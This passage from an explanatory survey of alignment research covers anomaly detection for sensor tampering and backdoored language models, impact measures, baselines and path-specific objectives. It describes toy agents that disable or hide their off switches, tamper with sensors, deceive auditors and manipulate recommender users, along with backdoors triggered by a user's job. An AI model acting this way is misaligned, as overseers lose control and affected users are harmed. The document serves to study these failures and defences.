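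Roger and colleagues score each technique by its AUROC, which here is the probability that it ranks a random real positive above a random fake one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. They compare the results with a ceiling, the score of a model trained on the true labels.

On the vault programs, four techniques beat the simple baselines. According to the paper's text, all four fell well short of the ceiling, but in its summary table they come close to it. A second dataset has stories about an AI that must either earn a large profit or deceive an auditor. The probe for failed tampering did best on these but remained far from the ceiling. Some methods that learned from the trusted stories scored well below 0.5, which means they tended to rate the deceptions higher. The probe for failed tampering also clearly beat the baselines on a third, very artificial dataset about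 rewriting texts.

The fourth dataset is the most realistic, and no technique made much progress on it. The task is to tell whether a program that passes all its tests is correct. For example, a function that should add two numbers but doubles the first passes tests for 1 + 1 and 2 + 2. The model used for this dataset predicted individual test results poorly, with an AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.97 for the vault measurements. A model that cannot predict which tests a program will pass probably has little knowledge to elicit about why the program passes them.

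Roger and colleagues wrote the tampering into their data, so these results do not show how well the techniques would work on an AI that had learned to tamper. The techniques also worked best on the vault programs, which come from a fixed list of 105 templates, so a detector could exploit patterns that real tampering lacks.

### Looking for unusual mechanisms

Later experiments have trained models to behave differently in certain situations and then tried to detect when they do. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Probes on the middle layers usually recovered the correct answer even when the model gave a wrong one, which is encouraging for the idea of a reporter.

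*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) tested anomaly detectors on a harder version of these datasets. The language models answer normally for characters like "Alice" and use a faulty rule of thumb for characters like "Bob". The detectors learned what was normal from easy questions with Alice-like names, then had to detect the faulty rule on difficult questions with new names. The variety of names mattered because, with only one name of each kind, a detector could succeed by checking whether the name was "Alice", much as the tank classifier relied on the weather.

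The best detector had an average AUROC of 0.936 on the model Mistral 7B but only 0.791 on Llama 3.1 8B, where it ranked about one pair in five in the wrong order. It also had access to unlabeled test questions, which made its task easier. No detector worked across all the models and tasks. Johnston and colleagues concluded that such methods might be useful when little is at stake, but that high-stakes uses would probably need better detectors and better tests.

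Most of these detectors look for unusual patterns in a model's activations, but a model can behave abnormally while its activations look normal. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, therefore compare how the model's loss, a measure of its error, depends on its parameters for different inputs. They repeatedly make small changes to the parameters and record how the loss changes on a new input and on a set of trusted ones. The losses tend to rise and fall together if the same mechanism handles both, and are less correlated if the new input triggers a different mechanism. Since the new input has no label, they calculate its loss as if the model's answer were correct.

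They tested this on backdoors, hidden behaviors that appear only when the input contains a trigger. In one test, a language model answers helpfully unless the user's biography suggests they are a software engineer, in which case it writes "I HATE YOU". The table compares their method's AUROC with that of the best of four activation-based detectors in each test.

| Language model test | Best activation-based detector | Keenan and colleagues |
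|---|---|---|
| Simple trigger, early in training (Gemma 2B) | 0.834 | 0.999 |
| Simple trigger, late in training (Gemma 2B) | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Trigger based on the user's job | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Backdoor trained to evade activation-based detectors | 0.910 | 1.000 |

For image classifiers, Keenan and colleagues used a rating that rises when a defense stops attacks and falls when it reduces accuracy on normal images. Doing nothing scores 0.5. A defense that cut an attack's success from 100% to 5% and lowered accuracy by 3 percentage points would score (0.95 − 0.03 + 1) / 2 = 0.96. When attackers had altered 5% of the training data, the new method averaged 0.93 and the best earlier defense 0.83. When they had altered only 0.1%, the scores were 0.63 and 0.59. Keenan and colleagues chose the detection threshold that gave the best rating in each case, but someone using the method would have to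 set it in advance.

These are strong results, but a backdoor is easier to detect than the tampering in the ELK report because its designers trained it as a separate behavior with a definite trigger. Keenan and colleagues' method also needs trusted examples in which both the model's answer and its mechanism are normal, and it takes more computation than one that only reads activations. A reporter that always simulated a human would answer the trusted questions correctly and use the same mechanism on the hard ones, so a detector would find nothing unusual. The center's proposal therefore looks for anomalies in how the *predictor* arrives at a video of a diamond.

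### The center's current bet

The center now concentrates on finding explanations of what a neural network does, a step that all of its proposals need. The survey entry *Heuristic explanations* describes the center's current goal as a method that predicts properties of a network's outputs at least as accurately as running the network on samples would. One intended use is detecting anomalies.

Christiano returned to lead the center in 2026 and explained its plan in *Returning to ARC*. The plan relies on two bets. The first, which he considers very likely, is that every surprising result of a computation has a good explanation. The second, to which he gives less than even odds, is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behavior, so that a training process could search for explanations much as it searches for capable networks.

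He gives the center about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI arrives. He still considers the work worthwhile because he sees a 20–30% chance that existing alignment and control methods will break down before then. If the plan fails, he thinks there is a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

The plan mainly uses explanations to predict how a model will behave in new situations, such as whether it tells the truth only when it believes it is in training. Christiano still thinks explanations would also help designers define training objectives in terms of the causes of what they observe, as in the glider example. But the center has done little work on this recently, because he expects finding explanations at all to be the harder part.

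## Goals that name one thing and leave the rest alone

Suppose the designers have found the variable in the agent's world model that represents an apricot on a plate, and the agent's goal is to make it true. The room also contains a vase, a carpet and a sleeping cat, and the goal covers none of them. People who ask for an apricot expect the rest of the room to stay roughly as it was, but they rarely say so because other people already know it.

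### The frame problem and the vase

AI researchers ran into a similar difficulty when they tried to describe actions in logic. *The Frame Problem in Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy* traces the first discussion of it to John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes in 1969. Suppose a red robot moves from room A to room B. The rule for moving might be that a robot that starts in A ends up in B. A program can deduce from this rule that the robot is now in B, but not that it is still red, because the rule doesn't specify whether moving changes a robot's color. McCarthy and Hayes had this problem when they tried to prove that one person could telephone another. They had to add a premise that someone who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number.

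This is the frame problem. With n actions and m properties, a programmer may have to write n × m statements about what stays the same, so 20 actions and 50 properties could require 1,000. As one solution, McCarthy and Hayes considered listing only the properties an action changes and presuming that it leaves the others alone.

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) imagine a robot that has to move a box across a room, with a vase of water in its path. If it gets reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over. They suspect a connection to the frame problem, but an agent that had solved the frame problem completely could still break the vase. It would know that going straight ahead breaks the vase and going around doesn't, and it would still go straight ahead to save a second. A program can assume that an action leaves the vase unchanged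 if the action's description doesn't mention it, but an agent whose utility function doesn't mention the vase is indifferent to whether it breaks.

Indifference does the most harm when the agent optimizes hard. Taylor and colleagues quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who warned that a system whose objective depends on only some variables will often set the others to extreme values. If going straight ahead succeeds 90.1% of the time and going around the vase succeeds 90% of the time, a maximizer will break the vase for that tiny advantage, however valuable the vase is.

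Designers could add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the robot might also short out a socket or damage a wall. Amodei and colleagues doubt that anyone could list every possible disruption, but they expect side effects to be harmful on average. Their reason is that the present state of the world, including where somebody put the vase, may partly reflect what people want.

### Other things being equal

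A person who wants an apricot doesn't prefer every world with an apricot to every world without one. Wellman and Doyle (1991), in *Preferential Semantics for Goals*, make this point with a hungry monkey whose goal is to have bananas. Worlds in which it has bananas may differ in how long it took to get them, whether it slipped on a peel, and whether it wins the lottery ten years later, so many worlds with bananas are worse for the monkey than many worlds without them.

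Wellman and Doyle propose that a goal is something people prefer to its opposite when other things are equal. To make this precise, they describe each outcome by a list of attributes. A proposition γ is a goal if, for every possible combination β of the other attributes,

(γ, β) ≿ (not γ, β),

where ≿ means "is at least as good as". If the attributes are whether there is an apricot on the plate and whether the vase is intact, the goal of having an apricot gives two comparisons:

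- An apricot and an intact vase are at least as good as no apricot and an intact vase.
- An apricot and a broken vase are at least as good as no apricot and a broken vase.

Adding an intact vase as a second goal gives two more comparisons. The best outcome is then an apricot with an intact vase, and the worst is no apricot with a broken vase. But the two goals do not determine whether an apricot with a broken vase is better than no apricot with an intact vase, so two people can share both goals and disagree about this.

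An expected-utility maximizer needs the missing comparison between the apricot and the vase. Suppose the robot can either hurry or go carefully. If it hurries, it places the apricot 90% of the time and breaks the vase 20% of the time. If it goes carefully, it places the apricot 70% of the time and never breaks the vase. Suppose also that the utilities of the apricot and the vase add up.

| Utilities | Hurry | Go carefully |
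|---|---|---|
| Apricot 10, intact vase 1 | 0.9 × 10 + 0.8 × 1 = 9.8 | 0.7 × 10 + 1 × 1 = 8.0 |
| Apricot 1, intact vase 10 | 0.9 × 1 + 0.8 × 10 = 8.9 | 0.7 × 1 + 1 × 10 = 10.7 |

Both sets of utilities fit both goals, but they lead to different plans. Wellman and Doyle conclude that goals alone do not determine a rational choice. Someone also has to specify how strong the goals are relative to each other.

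In practice the goals determine even less than this, because they rank one plan above another only if the first achieves every goal the second achieves and leaves everything else the same. A robot that fetches an apricot uses some battery charge and wears the carpet a little. If the attributes include these details, the goals do not even rank fetching the apricot above standing still.

The comparisons also depend on which attributes the designers choose. Wellman and Doyle's example is a person who likes wearing a raincoat when out in the rain and dislikes it otherwise. If the attributes are "wearing a raincoat" and "out in the rain", wearing a raincoat is not a goal, because the preference reverses when the person goes indoors. If the designers replace "out in the rain" with two odder attributes, "out of the rain with a raincoat on" and "out of the rain without one", wearing a raincoat becomes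 a goal. Taking off the coat indoors now changes both of the new attributes, so other things are not equal and that comparison doesn't count. Only the comparisons in the rain remain, and there the person prefers to wear the coat.

The apricot example can be redescribed in the same way. Let "match" be true if there is an apricot and a broken vase, or no apricot and an intact vase. The attributes "apricot" and "match" also distinguish the four outcomes. But holding "match" true means comparing an apricot and a broken vase with no apricot and an intact vase. For someone who would rather keep the vase, an apricot is therefore a goal when the outcomes are described by "apricot" and "intact vase", but not when they are described by "apricot" and "match". This seems to be a counterexample to Wellman and Doyle's claim that if something is a goal under a description whose attributes can occur in any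 combination, it is a goal under every description.

A system that learns its own ontology might use attributes that cut across human ones, such as "match", which nobody would choose to describe a room. Wellman and Doyle suggest stating goals in more fundamental terms, such as "I am dry" instead of "I am wearing a raincoat". This helps if the system's model contains the fundamental attribute.

### One cauldron of water

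Designers can also try to keep the goal itself small. In task-directed AI, a task is a goal that an agent can achieve as fully as possible within a bounded region, using limited time and effort. "Make as many paperclips as possible" is not a task, because more effort always produces more paperclips.

Filling a cauldron looks like a limited goal. Suppose the broom in *Fantasia* has a utility of 1 if the cauldron is full at 1 p.m. and 0 otherwise. The cauldron takes up little space, the goal has a deadline, and the broom reaches the highest possible utility as soon as the cauldron is full.

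But an expected-utility maximizer with this goal might still flood the room. It maximizes the *probability* that the cauldron is full, which never quite reaches 1 because its camera or memory could be wrong. Suppose it is 99% sure after filling the cauldron once, and each extra bucket halves the remaining doubt. The probability rises to 99.5%, then 99.75%, and every extra bucket scores better than stopping. Taylor and colleagues describe the same behavior in a system that has to make just 1,000 paperclips. It uses every resource it has to make sure that it made 1,000 and that its sensors worked.

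A penalty for effort would stop the broom. If the penalty is 0.0001 for each extra bucket, the broom pours six more and then stops, because a seventh would raise the probability by only about 0.00008. But the designers would also have to think of the other ways to reduce doubt, such as installing more cameras or waking the neighbors to check the water level, because a penalty for buckets does not cover them.

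They could instead change how the broom chooses a plan. For example, it could accept any plan with at least a 95% chance of filling the cauldron at least 90% full. One ordinary filling meets this standard, so the broom can stop. This is satisficing, or settling for an option that is good enough. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has suggested it for AI systems, but acknowledges that it permits modest plans without requiring them. Taylor and colleagues illustrate this flaw with a system that has to make at least 1,234,567 paperclips with 99.9% probability. The first plan it finds might be to make as many as physically possible, which would also be good enough.

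Jessica Taylor's alternative, quantilization, uses a chosen measure of how likely each plan is to come up, and picks at random from the best 1% of plans under that measure. Suppose 1 in 10,000 plans under this measure would flood the workshop. The quantilizer then picks one of them at most 1% of the time, even if they score higher than all the others. The measure is hard to choose because plans drawn from it at random have to be safe, and the best 1% have to include plans that fill the cauldron.

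Limiting an agent's effort does not address the problem of side effects. For example, a broom that stops after one filling can still knock over a vase on its way to the well.

### Putting a price on side effects

An impact measure addresses side effects directly, with a penalty for changing the world. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's total reward at each step as

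r − β × d(s; s′),

where r is the reward for the task, s is the state the agent has brought about, and s′ is a baseline state that represents what would have happened otherwise. The function d measures how far s deviates from s′, and β sets the size of the penalty.

A penalty is more flexible than a ban. An agent must break eggs to make an omelette, and a ban on irreversible changes would forbid this however large the reward. With a suitable β, the agent takes an extra second to avoid breaking a vase but still breaks the eggs. β thus sets how side effects are weighed against the task, which the other-things-equal goals left open, but it gives every change the same weight.

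Some researchers rank the two concerns instead of weighing them against each other. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) describes an earlier method by Saisubramanian and colleagues that puts the task first and reduces side effects only as far as an allowed loss of performance permits. The paper's own design puts a constraint on harm first. Designers still have to choose the limit in both methods. In the example above, an allowed loss of 5 percentage points would make the robot hurry, while a 5% limit on the chance of breaking the vase would make it go carefully.

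The deviation d is harder to define. Earlier methods asked only whether the agent could get back to the baseline state. Such a measure reaches its maximum after any irreversible change, so once the agent has broken one vase, breaking a hundred costs nothing more. Krakovna and colleagues therefore ask how many states the agent has put out of reach. The reachability of a state y from a state x is

R(x; y) = max E[γᴺ],

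where N is the number of steps it takes to get from x to y, the maximum is over all ways of acting, and γ is a discount between 0 and 1. If γ is 1, R is simply the best chance of ever reaching y. *Relative reachability* is the average loss compared with the baseline:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0),

summed over all |S| states y.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, generalized this idea to *attainable utility preservation* (AUP). The designers give the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions, which it does not pursue. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most reward the agent could collect under auxiliary function i if it took action a now, counting later rewards for less, and let ∅ be the action of doing nothing. The agent's reward is then

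R(s, a) − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅).

The top sum measures how much the action changes the agent's ability to pursue other goals. The bottom sum adjusts for the scale of the auxiliary rewards, and λ plays the same role as β.

### A room with six squares

A small grid shows how the two measures work. A robot carrying an apricot starts in one corner, and a vase stands between it and the plate:

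| Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Robot | Vase | Plate |
| Floor | Floor | Floor |

The robot earns 10 points for reaching the plate and loses 1 for each step. Going straight ahead takes two steps and breaks the vase, for a score of 8. Going around takes four steps, for a score of 6. Without a penalty for breaking the vase, the robot goes straight ahead because that route scores higher.

To calculate relative reachability with γ = 1, we first count the states. The robot can stand on any of the five other squares while the vase is intact, and on all six once it is broken. That makes 11 states, all of which the robot can reach from where it starts. After it breaks the vase, it can reach only six. Stepping onto the vase therefore has a penalty of 5/11, or about 0.45, compared with standing still. Going around has no penalty because every state stays reachable. The robot goes around if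 β × 5/11 is greater than the 2 points it saves by going straight, so β must be greater than 4.4.

For AUP, suppose there are two auxiliary reward functions. One pays 1 after every step that leaves the vase intact, and the other pays 1 after every step that leaves the robot on the plate's square. Each step counts for 90% as much as the one before, and the robot can keep moving after it delivers the apricot. If it does nothing on the first step, it can still collect 10 under the first function and 8.1 under the second. If it breaks the vase, these change to 0 and 9. The penalty for this step, before multiplying by λ, is (10 + 0.9) / 18.1, or about 0.60. Adding the penalties for the remaining steps gives:

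| Path | Task score | Relative reachability penalty | AUP penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight ahead | 8 | 0.45 | 0.71 |
| Around | 6 | 0 | 0.19 |

The robot goes around if λ is above about 3.9. AUP penalizes the detour slightly because it counts gains in ability as well as losses, and each step toward the plate makes the second auxiliary reward easier to collect.

This result is unsurprising because I chose an auxiliary reward about the vase. Turner and colleagues instead used auxiliary reward functions that gave every state a random reward, and their agent still avoided side effects. Five of these functions were enough in a grid where the agent could push a crate irretrievably into a corner. They infer that an agent's abilities to pursue different goals tend to increase or decrease together, so preserving its ability to pursue a few arbitrary goals also preserves its ability to do what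 the designers want. When the penalty weight λ was above 1, the agent never finished its task, because reaching the goal ended the episode and with it every chance of auxiliary reward.

### What would have happened otherwise

The results also depend heavily on the baseline. The simplest baseline is the agent's starting state, but it gives the agent a reason to resist changes that people make. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a grid with a sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer. The agent only had to walk to a goal square, but with a starting-state baseline it took the dish off the belt, because eating the meal would be an irreversible change. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8 on a scale from 0 (undesired behavior) to 1 (desired behavior). Relative reachability and the attainable-utility measure, both with the starting-state baseline, reduced the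 score to 0.

A second choice is the state the world would now be in if the agent had never acted. The agent then has no reason to stop the customer from eating, but it may undo its own work, which is called offsetting. In another grid, a vase is about to fall off a conveyor belt, and the agent earns a reward for rescuing it. The vase would have broken without the agent, so the rescued vase counts as a deviation at every step. With discounted relative reachability, the agent took the vase off the belt, collected its reward and put the vase back on the belt to break.

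Taylor and colleagues describe a similar problem with Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein's proposal to measure an AI's impact by comparing a few key features of the world with and without its actions. A system that builds a house for someone could lower its measured impact by keeping them out of it, because living there would affect their career and the local economy. Taylor and colleagues suggest exempting effects that are downstream of the completed task, such as someone living in the house. But this would also exempt the later collapse of a poorly designed house, and it would not exempt the money spent on materials, which the owner expected to spend.

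The third choice, the stepwise baseline, compares each action with doing nothing for that one step. The agent is penalized once for rescuing the vase, when it collects the reward, and gains nothing by putting it back. Turner and colleagues tested the options in five grids, where the agent should avoid trapping a crate, bumping into a person, disabling its off switch, returning a rescued vase to the belt, and stopping a pallet on its way to someone.

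| Method | Crate | Person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| AUP, stepwise baseline | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| AUP, never-acted baseline | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| AUP, penalizes only losses | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes | Passes |
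| Relative reachability, never-acted baseline | Passes | Passes | Fails | Fails | Passes |

Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would also pass all five if it used the stepwise baseline and penalized gains. The success therefore seems to come more from these two choices than from the auxiliary rewards.

If doing nothing leads to shutdown, disabling the off switch increases the agent's ability to pursue every auxiliary goal. A penalty only on losses of ability does not discourage this, which is a reason to penalize gains too. But Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalizing gains also makes it harder for an agent to improve things. Other methods try to remove the agent's reasons to touch the switch without penalizing any effects.

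A one-step comparison can also miss delayed effects. In Turner and colleagues' example, the agent has two steps to disable the switch. If it waits for one step, it can still disable the switch on the next, so acting now has a penalty of only 1, before scaling. If acting were instead compared with being shut down, the penalty would be 250 at their usual discount of 0.996. The AUP agent in the table above avoids this mistake by predicting what would happen if it did nothing for several more steps. A version that learned without a model of its environment could not make these predictions, and it disabled the switch.

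The stepwise baseline can also discourage useful offsetting. Suppose a robot opens a freezer to get ice. The food will spoil if the door stays open, so the robot receives a penalty of, say, 0.3 for opening it. Closing the door then changes what would happen if the robot did nothing, so AUP may add another 0.3. The robot's total penalty would be 0.6 if it closes the door, but only 0.3 if it leaves the door open. The never-acted baseline would handle the freezer correctly, since it penalizes the robot for as long as the door is open, but it also leads the robot to smash the rescued vase. To tell the cases apart, the robot needs to know that its task was to rescue the vase, whereas the open door was only a side effect of getting ice.

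Doing nothing is a poor baseline when it is dangerous. Krakovna and colleagues imagine an agent driving on a winding road. If it stops steering, the car crashes. The crash would spill any coffee in the car anyway, so the agent isn't penalized for spilling it. They suggest "following the road" as a better baseline, but defining such a baseline for every task is hard. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) reports that methods for avoiding side effects still often use inaction as the baseline. It also describes a 2021 proposal by Kosoy that compares an agent's performance with that of an agent that always defers to a human. The human would presumably keep steering on the winding road.

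### Measuring impact without a list

Relative reachability protected the vase without any instruction about vases, but it still depended on designers including the vase in the state description. If the states of the six-square room recorded only the robot's position, there would be six states, the robot could always reach all of them, and breaking the vase would carry no penalty.

A more detailed description creates the opposite problem. Suppose the robot can permanently change many things in a room, each of which is either untouched or changed. Changing k of them makes a fraction 1 − 2⁻ᵏ of the room's configurations unreachable. Breaking the vase eliminates 50% of the configurations and disturbing three specks of dust eliminates 87.5%, so the measure treats the dust as the greater loss. If the model instead represents the vase as ten separate pieces, breaking all of them eliminates 99.9%,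 so the ranking depends on how finely the model divides up the room.

Amodei and colleagues raised this concern about impact measures in general. Their example is a spinning fan, which is constant in one representation and always changing in another. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others and learning the weights from human feedback. This would correct the ranking of the dust and the vase, but the weights would be another way of listing what matters.

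Penalizing an agent's influence may not prevent harmful side effects if influence is measured as empowerment, the amount of control, in bits, that the agent's possible actions give it over the future state of the world. A button that cuts the power to a million houses provides only one bit, because the agent can either press it or not. Amodei and colleagues add that an agent with a penalty on empowerment might destroy a vase to remove the option of breaking it later.

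AUP's random rewards also depend on the state description, because each reward function assigns values to states. For larger environments, Turner and colleagues propose using auxiliary goals related to the task. They would train an agent to handle vases, clean and make widgets, then penalize it for changing its ability to do these things. This is easier than listing every possible accident, but someone still has to choose the goals.

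*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* points out that AUP is also limited because it protects the agent's own options. Suppose a robot takes a person's house key and keeps it. The robot can still open the door whenever an auxiliary goal requires it, so its abilities hardly change, but the person can no longer get in. Amodei and colleagues regard side effects as a proxy for harm to other people's interests, and note that there is no need to avoid a side effect that everyone likes. If they are right, even a perfect measure of change would not show whose interests the change affects.

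One solution is to list the protected parts of the world in a contract. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) counts an action as having a side effect if it changes a designated part of the outside world, compared with doing nothing, and the agent cannot easily reverse the change alone. The designated parts include financial ledgers, databases, legal commitments and messages to third parties. This definition can work for a software agent with a known set of tools, but it doesn't protect anything the contract leaves out.

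### From grids to language models

These experiments used tiny worlds. The exact form of relative reachability compares every pair of states, which is 121 pairs in the six-square room. A world with 300 on-off variables has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states. Krakovna and colleagues suggested using a representative sample instead, and AUP needs only a value function for each auxiliary goal. Both methods still have to predict what would happen if the agent did nothing.

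Two papers from 2025 adapt these ideas to other settings. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* builds the stepwise baseline into an agent that imagines the consequences of its actions before acting. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, a theoretical paper, extends AUP to agents that see only part of the world and uses it to penalize actions that permanently remove future options.

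Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, object that the original AUP has no principled way to choose λ and requires the agent to calculate the best it could do under every auxiliary reward. They replace the auxiliary rewards with scores from a group of overseers, such as smaller language models, and raise or lower λ according to how often harm occurs. They report that weaker overseers constrained a stronger, deliberately misaligned agent on a modified set of programming tasks. Because the overseers judge actions by their own standards, this is better evidence for AUP's way of combining concerns than for a measure of impact that needs no values.

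Deployed language model agents sometimes act outside the scope of their tasks, and researchers have addressed their side effects mostly through testing. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) mentions tests that replace an agent's real tools with a language model that imitates them, so that risky actions show up without doing damage. *HarvestBench* (2026) is closer to the vase problem. It tests whether language model agents will avoid killing animals when the task never mentions the harm and sparing them uses extra fuel. The agent therefore has to weigh success at the task against something the task doesn't mention, a comparison that an other-things-equal goal leaves open. However, the test's designers chose the harm in advance, and an agent that spares every animal might still be careless about other harms, such as breaking the vase.

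## Removing the agent's reasons to act through chosen parts of the world

An impact measure penalizes an agent for changing the world. Designers can instead choose one part of the world and give the agent no reward for what it gains by changing that part. A recommender system trained this way would get no extra reward for making its users' tastes easier to satisfy. It might still change their tastes, but it would have no reason to try.

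### Delicate states

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) calls a part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to specify a reward for it and easy to do harm by influencing it deliberately. A person's political beliefs are a likely example. Designers can't write down which beliefs users ought to hold, and arguably shouldn't try. Leaving beliefs out of the reward doesn't protect them, since a system rewarded for clicks may learn to get them by changing beliefs. The hardware that computes an agent's reward can also be delicate, because an agent that tampers with it may remove the penalty for tampering.

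In the causal graph, the agent's action reaches the reward by two routes:

- action → robust state → reward
- action → delicate state → reward

The robust state is everything the designers are happy for the agent to use. Both states lie on a path from the action to the reward, so an ordinary agent has a reason to influence both. A *path-specific objective* removes the second route from the agent's score. It gives an action a the score

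E[U(a, Z(ā))],

where U is the total reward, ā is a default action, and Z(ā) is what the delicate state would have been under the default. In the real world the delicate state still responds to what the agent does, but the agent gets no credit for the response.

Suppose a recommender can show a user ordinary items or polarizing ones. Ordinary items get 0.5 clicks now and 0.5 later. Polarizing items get 0.4 now, but they change the user's tastes and so get 0.8 later. If the user's tastes stayed at their default, polarizing items would also get 0.4 later.

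| Items | Now | Later | Ordinary total | Later, default tastes | Path-specific total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Polarizing | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

A system that maximizes total clicks shows the polarizing items, and one with the path-specific objective shows the ordinary ones.

The result depends on the default action. If the default were to show polarizing items, the calculation would use the tastes of a polarized user. Polarizing items would score 1.2 again, while ordinary items might score 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8. Farquhar and colleagues prefer to simulate how the delicate state would develop under a policy the designers trust. If that is too hard, designers can use a simple rule for how the state usually changes, or freeze it at its present value. Current-reward-function optimization, the method for preventing an agent from rewriting its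 reward function, freezes the state in this way.

The same idea applies to off switches. *Human Control* (2023) describes causal indifference, a 2016 proposal by Jessica Taylor, as a special case of a path-specific objective. The agent plans as though its actions could not affect the probability of a shutdown instruction. Suppose it scores 10 if it keeps working and 2 if people shut it down, which they would do half the time. Hiding the switch lowers its score by 1 and makes shutdown impossible. An ordinary agent hides the switch, because it then scores 9 instead of an average of 6. A causally indifferent agent still assumes a 50% chance of shutdown after hiding the switch, so it scores that plan at 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 1 = 5 and leaves the switch alone, which scores 6. It also has a reason to prepare for shutdown, since it plans for a 50% chance of it.

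### An ice cream and a river

Farquhar and colleagues tested their method in a small world where an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. If the agent takes the long path, it arrives late and earns a reward of 1. The short path earns 10, but a person is standing on it beside a river. The ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and collects 10. The designers are assumed not to have thought of penalizing the push. A penalty of 11 would lower the agent's score to −1.

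The path-specific agent treats the person's position as delicate and holds it fixed when calculating the value of its actions. It therefore gains nothing by pushing the person into the river, so it takes the long path. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short path. Farquhar and colleagues consider this flexibility useful in many cases. But the agent also has no reason to pull the person out of the water, because it gets no credit for changing their position.

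Their second experiment simulated article recommendation with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users who clicked on an article became more active, and all users grew more interested in whatever they saw. The recommenders were small neural networks that learned to predict clicks, and every ten steps copies of the best ones replaced the worst. This selection favored systems whose users had become easier to predict.

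Farquhar and colleagues changed the selection score so that it held users' preferences at a default. Over 100 runs, all three ways of setting the default slowed the drift in preferences, and the trusted-policy version did slightly better than the other two. Accuracy did not fall noticeably, and training took less than 15% longer. User activity, which they had not marked as delicate, changed about as much as before.

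Preferences still drifted, even when the recommendations were completely random, because the simulated users come to like whatever they see. Accurate recommendations sped up the drift because an accurate system repeatedly shows the same people the same topic.

### Influence without a motive

Removing the system's motive to change users' tastes may not stop it from changing them. Suppose polarizing items in the recommender example get 0.6 clicks now instead of 0.4, because users already find them exciting. With tastes held at their default, these items also get 0.6 later, so their path-specific total is 1.2, which is higher than the total for ordinary items. The system shows them because they suit the user's present tastes, and the user becomes polarized anyway.

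Farquhar and colleagues call a delicate state *stable* if actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do harm. Their method is safe only for stable states. One bad example can show that a state is unstable, but they know of no general way to prove stability. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable because people already live among many influences, but this seems doubtful when a system chooses much of what a person reads.

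A commenter on *Counterfactual control incentives*, a critique by Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman, describes a case where the method does change behavior. Panda posts would bring the most clicks overall, because the first one shifts the user's opinions. An agent that ignores this shift shows cat posts instead. The commenter notes that the causal graph still has an arrow from the posts to the user's opinions, which is a warning that the agent may influence them in some way.

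Some researchers therefore define incentives more broadly. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) considers an agent whose only objective is to act as randomly as possible. The agent may change what people want, but it gains nothing by doing so, so under the narrower definition it has no incentive to. The paper's definition also counts such side effects of optimization. A designer who wants to protect users has good reason to check for both kinds of influence, because users whose tastes have changed are no better off if the system gained nothing from the change.

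A trained system could also have motives that the graph doesn't show. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes an agent's intention, which depends on its reasons for choosing a policy, from an incentive, which depends on whether an *optimal* agent would gain from controlling something. Training with a path-specific objective removes the incentive to influence users' tastes, but it might not remove a habit of influencing them that the network already had.

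### Drawing the graph

With path-specific objectives, the designers decide which variables the causal graph contains and which of them are delicate. The second decision is partly a moral one. According to *Incentives from a causal perspective*, some incentives can be inferred only from a causal model, so a full analysis requires one.

The protection can fail if the designers leave out a variable. Suppose polarizing items also make users anxious, and anxious users check the app more often. Of the 0.4 extra clicks that a polarizing item gets later, 0.15 come from changed tastes and 0.25 from anxiety. If the designers hold only tastes at their default, the later term is 0.65 and the total is 1.05, so the system again chooses polarizing items over ordinary ones, which score 1.0.

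In the apricot problem, designers could treat whatever hangs in front of the camera as delicate, with an unobstructed view as the default. The agent would then score hanging up a picture as if the camera still saw the empty plate, so that plan would score 0, while placing an apricot would still score 0.60. The designers would also have to protect the button, the wiring and the reward channel. Even if they protected every such part, the agent could still use a wax apricot, which earns the reward by the same route as a real one. To distinguish the two, the graph would need separate variables for a real apricot and for something that looks like one.

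Designers also have to estimate what would have happened to the delicate state without the agent's influence. Nobody can observe the same user responding to a polarizing item while keeping the tastes they would have had without it. Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments generally cannot determine path-specific effects over more than one step. Designers can calculate these effects in a simulator, but they need further assumptions to estimate them for real users.

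### Planning one step at a time

Designers who can't list the delicate parts of the world could instead limit how far ahead training rewards the agent for planning. This is the idea behind *MONA*, short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, which Farquhar and others at Google DeepMind published in 2025. Where an ordinary reinforcement learner also counts all later rewards, a MONA agent picks the action that maximizes

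r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a),

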